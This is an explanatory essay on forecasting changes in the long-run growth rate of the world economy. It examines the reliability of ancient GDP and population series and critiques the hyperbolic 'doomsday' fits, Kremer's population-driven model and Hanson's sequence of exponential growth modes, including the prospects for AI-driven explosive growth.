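# Forecasting changes in the long-run rate of economic growth, including AI-driven growth, from historical data

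## What a growth regime is and how the historical record was built

The world economy grows by about 3% a year, fast enough to double in a little over twenty years. In the early farming millennia it grew by a few hundredths of a percent a year and took a thousand years or more to double. Economists, and more recently researchers concerned with advanced AI, have used the historical record to ask whether the growth rate will shift again, when, and in which direction. The data are few and mostly rough, and they contain two trends that point to very different futures.

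### The basic measures

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next. Its doubling time, the number of years it takes to double at a constant growth rate, is about 70 divided by that percentage. GWP doubles every 35 years at 2% annual growth and every 1,000 years at 0.07%. This approximation becomes less accurate as growth gets faster. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, it gives a doubling time of 2.3 years instead of the correct 2.6.

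Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays fixed, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. It is superexponential when the rate rises over time. In the table below, output starts at 100 and initially grows at 1% a year on both paths. The rate then stays at 1% on the exponential path and rises in proportion to output on the superexponential path.

| Output | Exponential: year reached | Growth rate | Superexponential: year reached | Growth rate |
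|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 200 | 70 | 1% | 50 | 2% |
| 400 | 140 | 1% | 75 | 4% |
| 800 | 210 | 1% | 88 | 8% |
| 1,600 | 280 | 1% | 94 | 16% |

The superexponential doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and the formula reaches infinity in year 100. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the level. No real economy can follow such a curve to its end, but hyperbolic curves fit the long record fairly well, and much of the dispute is about how to interpret that fit.

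A growth regime is a long period in which the growth rate, or the rule that governs it, stays roughly the same. If a regime means a steady rate, there have been about three. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry, 2023) finds that population was roughly level before 10,000 BCE, typically grew by about 0.1% a year from then until the 18th century, and has typically grown by about 1% a year since. But if a regime is defined by the rule that growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, everything up to about 1900 might be a single regime, and the main thing to explain is why it ended.

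### Two trends that conflict

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled a GWP series that runs from one million BCE to 2019. These are its average growth rates since 10,000 BCE:

| Period | GWP, start to end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.005% | 15,000 |
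| 5000–4000 BCE | 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.035% | 2,000 |
| 4000–1000 BCE | 2.9 to 22 | 0.07% | 1,000 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 22 to 78 | 0.13% | 550 |
| 1–1000 CE | 78 to 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 120 to 274 | 0.17% | 420 |
| 1500–1820 | 274 to 741 | 0.31% | 220 |
| 1820–1870 | 741 to 1,128 | 0.84% | 82 |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 to 2,767 | 2.1% | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 to 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 |
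| 1973–2019 | 16,009 to 73,640 | 3.4% | 21 |

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, picks three milestones from this series. Growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. These dates are approximate. In the same series, growth averaged 0.31% in 1000–1100, then stalled, then averaged 0.37% in 1400–1500, and no interval averages 3% until the 1950s. Even so, the second tenfold increase in the growth rate was much faster than the first, taking between five hundred and a thousand years rather than around six thousand. Davidson notes that naively extending this sequence gives growth of 30% a year within a few decades.

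The other trend is in frontier GDP per person, which is output per person in the richest and most technologically advanced countries. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier. Davidson puts American growth at about 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only major departure from that trend, though growth was less steady in England and Western Europe. Roodman, starting from 1820, gets 1.7%. Neither figure shows the acceleration in the table.

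The two trends can coexist because GWP growth has three parts: growth at the frontier, catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth. Catch-up is temporary, as it was in Japan. The United Nations expects population growth to fall from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100 even in its high projection. What remains is mostly the frontier's steady advance, which is why a forecaster who starts from the modern record ends up with GWP growth of 2.5% a year or less. One who starts from the last ten thousand years ends up with an explosion. (Davidson's explanation for the end of the acceleration is that richer people began to have fewer children.)

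### Where the ancient figures come from

The idea of systematically estimating a nation's income dates from the 17th century at the earliest (Asterisk, *GDP*). Every earlier figure for gross world product (GWP) is a modern estimate of population multiplied by a modern estimate of income per person. The 10,000 BCE value of $1.6 billion, for example, is 4 million people times $400 each (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

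For population before 10,000 BCE, Roodman follows the economist Michael Kremer in using three estimates that Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The second is a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre multiplied by an area of 85 million square kilometres. Scientific American later reported a genetic estimate of at most 55,500 early humans a million years ago, less than half of Deevey's figure. The genetic estimate may not be more accurate, because Roodman cautions about a similar one that such methods measure only the breeding population that left descendants, not everyone who was alive.

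The main source for the period from 10,000 BCE onward is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and both men were candid about how much they had guessed. Guinnane (2021) reconstructs their methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. They worked backwards from the earliest census, gave identical growth rates to places they thought similar, and inferred populations from the density they believed a given type of economy could support. For Burma, they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, and they gave figures back to 400 BCE. Their estimates for England rise by exactly 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and by the same number between 1650 and 1700. Newberry adds that they based their estimates for the world before 10,000 BCE partly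 on the density of present-day gorillas.

McEvedy and Jones set world population in the year 1 well below an earlier estimate because the lower number fitted better on "the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Guinnane infers that they wanted population to grow at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. This matters a great deal for forecasting, because a researcher who uses their figures to test whether growth in the farming era was constant or rising is partly testing what they assumed. This problem is a large part of why researchers dispute whether the ancient data can show steady acceleration at all.

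The income figures are based on the work of Angus Maddison, an economic historian who estimated world output per person from 1820 and later extended his estimates back to the year 1. He used 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries, and put bare subsistence at $400 a year. Later scholars have revised some of his numbers substantially. Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* includes Emanuele Felice's summary of the newer work on Europe, which puts income in 1500 above $1,000, compared with Maddison's $771. The higher figure implies that more of Europe's growth came before 1500 and less in the centuries after.

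De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, extended income estimates back a further million years. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that this relationship had always held and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. A population growing by 0.1% a year would have an income per person about $117 higher than one that was not growing.

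The reasoning is Malthusian. In a poor society, extra food leads to population growth, so slow population growth is evidence of near-subsistence living. De Long gives a fuller version of the argument in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014), noting that well-fed settlers in the Americas multiplied at about 2.5% a year, while world population grew by 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. Skeletons are also evidence of poverty, since adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 before agriculture and today. De Long acknowledges that this kind of inference lets one "make data up out of thin air" when data are lacking. The skeletons support the conclusion that incomes were low, but they reveal little about small changes in income from one century to the next.

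De Long's preferred series also multiplies income growth since 1800 by four, to allow for goods that nobody could buy in 1800 at any price. He calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. GWP rises about 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and about 59-fold without it.

Roodman rejects both steps. The link between income and population growth comes from the period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, so it is a doubtful guide to the period when those conditions held. De Long's method also produced a substantial rise in world income per person from the year 1 to 1000 and a slight one from 1000 to 1500, whereas Maddison's later figures fell from $467 to $453 and then rose to $566. Roodman instead fixes income per person at $400 up to 10,000 BCE, uses Maddison's values (with revisions for Western Europe) where they exist, and fills the gaps by assuming that income moved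 with population. In the resulting series, income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made the surviving Europeans richer.

Under these assumptions, income per person rises by only 17% between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, while population rises 42-fold. Almost all the growth in ancient GWP therefore comes from the population estimates, so a curve that fits both series has not passed two independent tests.

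### How wrong the figures could be

The best-known error ranges come from HYDE, a database of past population and land use built for environmental modellers. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) puts the uncertainty in world population at ±1% in 2000, ±5% in 1900, ±10% in 1800, ±25% in 1700, ±50% in 850, ±75% in the year 1 and ±95% in 10,000 BCE. Roodman gives ±100% for 10,000 BCE, which is close to the HYDE team's own range of under 10,000 to 8.9 million people, with a best estimate of 4.4 million. The team based the ranges partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on judgement, and attached no probabilities to them. The ranges also exclude errors in income estimates.

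The published population series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but De Long says this agreement does not make them correct. Their compilers copied one another. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from decades earlier, Kremer took his figures from McEvedy and Jones, and De Long took his from Kremer. Maddison used McEvedy and Jones extensively for the years before 1500, and the HYDE team used both. The spliced series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* also relies on growth rates from Maddison's successors for everything before 1990.

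Compilers' population estimates can differ widely. For 5000 BCE, Roodman's series has 5 million people and HYDE has 19 million. Population growth in Roodman's series averages under 0.005% a year for the five millennia before that date and 0.07% for the five after. In HYDE, the two averages are 0.03% and 0.05%. The earliest milestone in the acceleration story, when growth passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, therefore depends heavily on which series a researcher uses.

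The broad contrast between ancient and modern growth is much safer, because errors in population estimates make little difference to a growth rate averaged over ten thousand years. Combining the HYDE bounds in the most extreme ways gives average population growth of 0.02% to about 0.1% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. That range is wide, but all of it is far below modern rates. The data can show that growth is now many times faster than it was in antiquity, but they are a poor guide to how it changed in between.

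### The outside view and its small sample

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people forecast better when they supplement an inside view, built from the particulars of the case, with an outside view, based on what happened in similar cases. Someone planning a kitchen renovation can add up the steps in the plan, or can ask how long other people's kitchens took. Roodman applies this idea to the world economy. The inside-view forecast is that growth will drift down to 2.5% or less. An outside view would be based on how often, and by how much, growth has changed in the past.

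Forecasters have hardly any past cases to work from. Growth accelerated markedly with the agricultural revolution and with the industrial revolution. A researcher might count the arrival of toolmaking or of language as a third transition, though the figures for it are the weakest. Hardly anyone foresaw these transitions. Historians named and dated them in hindsight, and nobody kept an equivalent list of false starts, such as the spurt in Roodman's series between 1000 and 1200 that ended in two centuries of stagnation.

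Forecasters can enlarge the sample, but none of the ways to do so is very satisfying. Roodman treats every interval in the series as an observation, which yields 35 in the preferred estimate, but compilers filled in many of those intervals by assumption. Splitting the world into regions would in principle supply separate histories, but Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, and the record for the Americas before European contact is too short and uncertain to model. A forecaster must also decide which part of the past to count, since 150 years of steady frontier growth also provide a base rate. Davidson gives the recent trend more weight for the near future, because its data are better, and the long trend more weight as the forecast horizon lengthens.

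The next regime does not have to be faster. In Roodman's series, growth in the first millennium CE was about a third as fast as in the millennium before. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that the acceleration of output slowed during the 20th century and reversed in the last fifty years of the data. The table above also shows a slowdown, from 4.9% a year up to 1973 to 3.4% afterward. Davidson thinks that explosive growth this century is plausible and that stagnation is highly plausible too.

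## The 1960 "doomsday" equation and Kremer's population test

Well before anyone had a long series for world output, three engineers fitted a hyperbola to world population and extrapolated it to a date in November 2026, which has now passed. Most later work still starts from their equation, and the date follows from it in a few lines of algebra.

### Where the infinite date comes from

Suppose that a population or an economy of size y grows at the rate s·y^B, where s is a constant and B, the scale effect, determines how strongly growth rises with size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. Doubling the size doubles the growth rate if B is 1 and raises it by about 41% if B is 0.5.

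The yearly increase is the growth rate times the level, so

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Moving every y to the left gives

y^−(1+B) dy = s dt

and integrating from a starting level y₀ at time 0 gives

y^−B = y₀^−B − sBt

The left side shrinks as y grows. The right side falls by the same amount, sB, every year, so it is a straight line heading for zero. It gets there at time

t_c = y₀^−B / (sB)

and at that moment y is infinite. Any positive B, however small, produces such a date.

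Since s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, the time from then until the predicted date is 1 divided by (B × that rate). A series growing at 2% a year has 50 years left if B is 1, and 100 if B is 0.5. So anyone who fits a hyperbola to a fast-growing modern series will find a date within a lifetime or so, whatever happened in antiquity.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) contrasts human populations with animal ones. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People can communicate and form coalitions, so the three engineers thought a larger human population might be better at overcoming natural hazards. They proposed the rule above, that the growth rate rises with population.

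They tested it on 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, taken from encyclopedias, almanacs and United Nations publications, after discarding estimates that seemed to be copies of others. Their best fit was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

which corresponds to a B of about 1.01. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, which is far too wide to pick out a day. The day they chose was a Friday the 13th and also von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), a University of Illinois alumni profile. Roodman suspects that they settled on the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other constants around it.

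This table compares the formula with the actual population. The figures up to 1990 are the ones Kremer used, and the 2000 figure is from GeoRank, which republishes UN data. The 2020 figure is calculated back from 15 November 2022, the UN's date for the eight-billionth person, as reported in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The last figure is the UN projection in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

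| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% too low |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 11% too low |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |
| 1 July 2026 | about 475 | 8.30 | 57 times too high |

For three decades after 1960, the world's population was, if anything, larger than the formula predicted. The predictions overtook the actual population in the 1990s and were far too high to be useful twenty years later.

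Newspapers and magazines around the world discussed the paper, as MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. Its authors probably did not expect the outcome they described. They joked that future generations would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", and they ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues from that discussion that von Foerster expected limits of some kind to intervene. But the authors did make one serious claim for the method, calculating that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about 10 years. Each of these errors is between an eighth and a quarter of the time then remaining,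 so the predictions improve mostly because the date is closer, and only if the rule continues to hold.

### Kremer's mechanism

The engineers' 1960 equation fit the population data well, but they offered only a loose explanation based on coalitions. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) explained the fit economically by combining two older ideas.

One of Kremer's assumptions is that technology, A, grows at the rate g·p, where p is population and g is research productivity per person. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions. Everyone can benefit from them because any number of people can use an idea at once, and inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers use it or a billion.

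The other idea is the Malthusian one that extra output leads to extra people, which keeps income per person near a steady level. Output is A·p^α, where A is technology and p is population, and α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. For income per person, A·p^(α−1), to stay constant, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if α is two-thirds.

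Putting the two together gives

population growth rate = [g/(1−α)]·p

which is the hyperbolic rule with B equal to 1.

Kremer also worked out B under less convenient assumptions about invention. If ψ measures how strongly research output rises with the number of people, and φ measures how much existing technology helps to produce more, then B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ). If every invention adds a fixed amount to technology, rather than a fixed percentage, φ is 0 and B falls to about two-thirds, which is still high enough for the model's population to become infinite at a finite date.

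A rival explanation is that technology accelerates by itself and population follows. To match the historical record, φ would have to be about 4, which means that each doubling of technology would make technology grow eight times as fast. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such acceleration. This argument rules out a constant φ for all of history. Kremer concedes that φ could have been high once and lower later, but considers this implausible.

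### The regression and its errors

Kremer used population figures from Deevey, McEvedy and Jones, and the UN for 37 intervals between one million BCE and 1990, and compared the average population growth rate in each interval with the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more annual growth, with a standard error of 0.026. The intercept was almost exactly zero, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

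Kremer's estimate nearly reproduces the 1960 curve. Kremer did not use the slope to forecast a date, but with 5.33 billion people in 1990, it implies population growth of 2.8% a year and an infinite population 36 years later, in 2026.

When Kremer let the data choose the scale effect, the answer depended on the details:

| Estimates of B (standard error) | All intervals | Without the 1970s and 1980s |
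|---|---|---|
| Long intervals count for more | 1.03 (0.08) | 1.22 (0.11) |
| All intervals count equally | 1.43 (0.12) | 0.91 (0.10) |

Kremer advised taking these numbers "with a grain of salt". The spread between them is several times the stated standard errors. Those errors are also doubtful, because Roodman finds that Kremer treats random shocks inconsistently between short and long intervals.

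Kremer gave several reasons to think that errors in the population data did not produce his result. Random errors should weaken the pattern, because underestimating the population at one date exaggerates the growth that follows, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly. Errors in the oldest growth rates are large as percentages but tiny in absolute terms, since growth was close to zero on any estimate. The slope was also positive in three other compilations, at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82, and within Europe, China and India separately. If McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps by assuming constant growth, that would have biased the test against the model.

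The point about random errors is sound. The agreement between compilations is weaker evidence, because the compilers borrowed heavily from one another. The last argument is only half right. Interpolating at a constant rate would smooth out changes in growth within the farming era, but not the contrast between that era and the modern one, which drives most of the result. When Kremer gave the long early intervals more weight, the share of variation explained fell from 92% to 62%. With equal weights, the relationship also temporarily lost statistical significance, at least by the usual test, in samples ending around the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Kremer's better evidence for the premodern period is a set of long averages, in which population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from then to 1600. There are only three of these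 averages, and the first two rest on the weakest data.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compared regions instead of using a time series. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further while they were separated.

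| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | not calculated |

By 1500 the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, fire-making and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so Kremer put the probability of this match at 1 in 24 if population had no effect, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

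Those odds treat every order as equally likely, which is generous to the model because a large region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more varied climates. Either could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on ideas. The model predicts the order of the regions better than their population densities. It puts the density of the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimate, and to match the Old World it needs a link between population and growth more than six times as strong as the one in the regression. Kremer attributes part of the gap to poor population figures for 10,000 BCE and to differences in land. The comparison is good evidence that isolation and small populations hold technology back, but it does little to establish whether B is 1, 0.5 or something else, and the date depends on B.

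### Later curves and their dates

Researchers later repeated the exercise with output, using Maddison's and De Long's estimates. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) fitted hyperbolas to Maddison's figures for the years 1 to 1973. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2016) used the fact that one divided by output falls along a straight line when B is 1. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) used population, output and stock-market indices, and added oscillations that get faster as the date approaches.

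| Fit | Series | B | Infinite date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | World output, 1000–1955 | 1 | 1972 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | World output, 1–1973 | 1 | 1987 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | World output, 1–1973 | 0.5 | 2005 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Population, 1–1973 | 1 | 2014 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 1–1958 | 1.01 | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | Population, 0–1998 | about 0.7 | 2056 |
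| Korotayev and Malkov | Population, 1–1973 | 0.5 | 2065 |
| Johansen and Sornette, no oscillations | Population, 0–1998 | about 0.5 | 2078 |

The dates span more than a century. All four of Korotayev and Malkov's curves explain over 99.5% of the variation in their series, yet their two dates for output are 18 years apart and their two for population are 51 years apart. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that when they let the date vary freely, many solutions fitted almost equally well, and that the fit to world output looked satisfactory with the date set at 2040, 2050 or 2060. Their main estimate, 2052 plus or minus 10 years, comes from adding or dropping a few data points and refitting a population curve that includes oscillations. The margin therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about which curve to use.

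Regional dates are even further apart. Nielsen's curves reach infinity in 1897 for the former Soviet Union, 1929 for Western Europe and 2040 for Asia. The curve that Africa followed until 1820 would have reached it in 2473.

### Why a close fit proves little

Population and output are running totals. Each value includes nearly all the earlier growth, so neighbouring points are far from independent evidence. The last few values are also so much larger than the rest that they dominate the usual measure of fit. Nielsen calls the fit to world output "remarkably good", although the figure for the year 1 is 77% away from the curve.

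Total population can also stay close to a predicted curve after the growth rule behind the curve has failed. The 1960 formula implied that population growth would rise from 2.1% to 2.7% a year during the 1980s, but actual growth was about 1.8%. Because population had started the decade above the curve, the actual and predicted totals were still reasonably close in 1990. Anyone checking only the totals would have noticed the failure ten or fifteen years late.

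Kremer's method is better in this respect because it tests whether the size of the population explains the growth that follows. But it has trouble separating the effect of population size from the effect of time. Kremer found that the calendar year explained almost nothing, but that an exponential function of the year could, for some choices of its constant, displace population from the regression. The data are therefore consistent with growth rising because the population gets larger, or with growth rising over time for some other reason. A forecaster who adopts the second explanation has no grounds for expecting a date at which population becomes infinite.

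### What the slowdown does to the date

UN estimates now put the peak of population growth, 2.14% a year, in 1963 rather than 1968. With B equal to 1, the simple formula gave 47 years to infinity from that peak, or a date of 2010. Growth in 2026 is about 0.83%, so the same formula gives 120 years, or a date around 2147. On a true hyperbola the remaining time would shrink by one year every year, but it has grown by more than 70 years since 1963. The UN expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Growth will then be zero, and the formula will no longer give a date.

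Johansen and Sornette argue that friction and similar effects keep real systems from reaching a singularity, just as friction stops a spinning coin. On their view, the slowdown after growth peaked, about 80 years before the predicted date, could mean that the transition has begun. That might be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth now count as evidence for it.

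Kremer's full model allows for the slowdown through the same fall in fertility that Davidson points to. The effect on technology depends on φ. If φ is 1, technology's growth rate rises as long as population does, then levels off. If φ is below 1, technology's growth rate eventually becomes proportional to that of population, and falls slowly towards zero if population stops growing. Output does not go to infinity in either case once population has levelled off. It could do so only if something other than people produced the ideas, and the quantity of that thing rose with output as population once did.

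## Hanson's sequence of exponential growth modes

The long record can also be described as a few periods of growth at a steady rate, each far faster than the one before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, fits such a sequence to two million years of world output. If the pattern held once more, the economy would switch within about a century to doubling every couple of weeks. Hanson revised the paper several times in 2000, and the estimates below are from the 3 May 2000 revision unless another date is given.

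### The data and the four-term fit

Hanson started from De Long's preferred series, which multiplies income growth since 1800 by four, but replaced Deevey's population figures for the time before 10,000 BCE. He used about 10,000 people in two million BCE, a figure based on genetic evidence, and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. The resulting series had 54 data points.

Hanson calls each exponential component of world output, such as farming or industry, a growth mode. In the simpler version of the model, output is the sum of several modes, each growing at its own fixed rate from the start. A fast mode is at first too small to notice, but it eventually overtakes the others, and total growth approaches its rate.

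| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Largest component from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for this fit, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the exponential fit, because a sum of four exponentials has eight adjustable constants and a simple hyperbola has at most three. Hanson found no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode. It seems to be there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a sum of exponentials allows, but a fit with three exponentials was visibly much worse.

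### Sharp and gradual transitions

To do without the unnamed mode, Hanson joined the modes with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to combine inputs that can partly replace one another. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, then

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a is the CES power. A power of 1 gives the simple sum. It follows from the formula that total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and that the new mode's weight is

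y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The weight is one half when the modes are equal in size, whatever the power. The closer the power is to zero, the more gradual the transition between modes. When the new mode is 100 times as large as the old, its weight is 99% if the power is 1, but only 61% if the power is 0.094.

With this formula, three modes were enough:

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output due to the mode | CES power |
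|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million | 550 million BCE | – | about 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BCE | 2^7.3, about 150 times | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 2^7.9, about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 CE | 2^7.2, about 140 times | over 9.2 so far | 0.094 |

The first row describes the growth of the largest animal brains since the Cambrian explosion. Hanson added it as a reference for what came before human economies, and it is not part of the fit. The CES version has as many adjustable constants as the four-term sum and fits slightly better, with a total squared error 8.5% smaller.

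The two powers have a plausible economic interpretation. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so it replaced hunting quickly once it was ahead. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms. By the weighting formula, farming's influence on growth rose from 10% to 90% within three farming doublings, or about 2,400 years. The same rise in industry's influence takes 68 industry doublings, from about 1800 to about 2230.

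On this fit, the industrial revolution is only half finished. This puzzled an early reader, the programmer Hal Finney (2000), who asked in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* whether world agriculture could really still be larger than industry, and doubted that industry could sustain a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson (2000) replied under the same title that growth halfway through a transition is only half its final rate, so the observed doubling time of about 15 years was consistent with the model. He promised to look into the question about agriculture, and in the May revision he concedes that much of the non-farming economy has to count as part of the old mode. "Farming" and "industry" are therefore loose labels, and the 6.3 years is an extrapolation of where growth seemed to be heading, a faster doubling than the world economy has ever achieved.

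### From 6.3 years to two weeks

Hanson observed that each growth mode in the CES table was between 140 and 250 times as fast as the one before, and that each raised output by a broadly similar number of doublings. He then treated these past values as samples from a fixed distribution and assumed that the values for the next transition would come from the same distribution.

The speed forecast is a division. A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so

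- 329 / 2^7.2 = 2.2 weeks
- 329 / 2^7.3 = 2.1 weeks
- 329 / 2^7.9 = 1.4 weeks

With unrounded inputs, Hanson gets doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He calls this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow by a factor of nearly seven million in a year.

The other version of the model, the four-term sum, gives a much less precise forecast. Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, it gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up repeats. The two longest come from the jumps into and out of the unnamed mode. Because the two versions fit the data almost equally well, a range from under three weeks to four years is a fairer summary of the fits, though Hanson prefers the CES version and there are good reasons to distrust a mode that nobody can identify.

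Even a transition as gradual as the industrial revolution would be abrupt in calendar time. Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006) gives an example in which growth is 6% in 2040 and the change in 2041 could pass for an ordinary fluctuation. Growth is then 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046.

### Dates from 1963 to 2162

The timing forecast depends on which past pattern the forecaster assumes will repeat. Hanson first counted how many doublings of output each mode had added beyond what the earlier modes would have produced alone. Industry had already added more than 9.2 doublings, against 7.6 for farming and 8.9 for hunting, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he wrote.

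Hanson also tried counting a mode's doublings only after it becomes dominant. For industry, the count then starts in 2020. Adding 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each gives a date of about 2067, and adding 8.9 gives about 2075.

| Assumption | If industry matches farming | If it matches hunting | If it matches brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES, all doublings due to the mode | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
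| CES, doublings while the mode dominates | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |

The four-term sum gives one more date, 1963, if industry matches the unnamed mode. The data give no reason to prefer one way of counting over another. The dates in the middle row also depend heavily on the 6.3-year doubling time. With a 15-year doubling time, the same counts from 2020 would end in about 2134, 2153 and 2260.

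### Checking the model against the 20th and 21st centuries

Hanson tested the model by refitting both versions to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. Output in De Long's series grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, while the four-term sum predicted a factor of 35 and the CES version a factor of 22. The CES version put the midpoint of the industrial transition at about 2060, compared with 2020 when fitted to the full data, but its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.

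The result for the four-term sum is impressive, since on the full data its fastest mode did not become the largest until 1903. But Hanson chose the form of the model knowing how the 20th century had turned out, so the result is not quite a forecast. About a factor of two in the 37 comes from De Long's allowance for new goods, if that allowance accrued evenly over the two centuries. The version that passed the test is consistent with a next doubling time anywhere between weeks and years, while the version behind the two-week forecast missed by 40%.

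With the CES estimates, the weighting formula gives growth of about 5% a year in 2000 and nearly 6% in 2026, on the way to 11.6%. World output is actually growing by about 3% a year, or nearly 4% if De Long's allowance for new goods continues at its average pace. The formula implies that growth should be rising, but it has been lower since 1973 than in the two decades before. Industry's final doubling time of 6.3 years, from which the two-week forecast starts, now looks much too short.

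### How the forecast changed between versions

Hanson's first forecast was milder than his later ones. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) suggested that the economy might move within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years.

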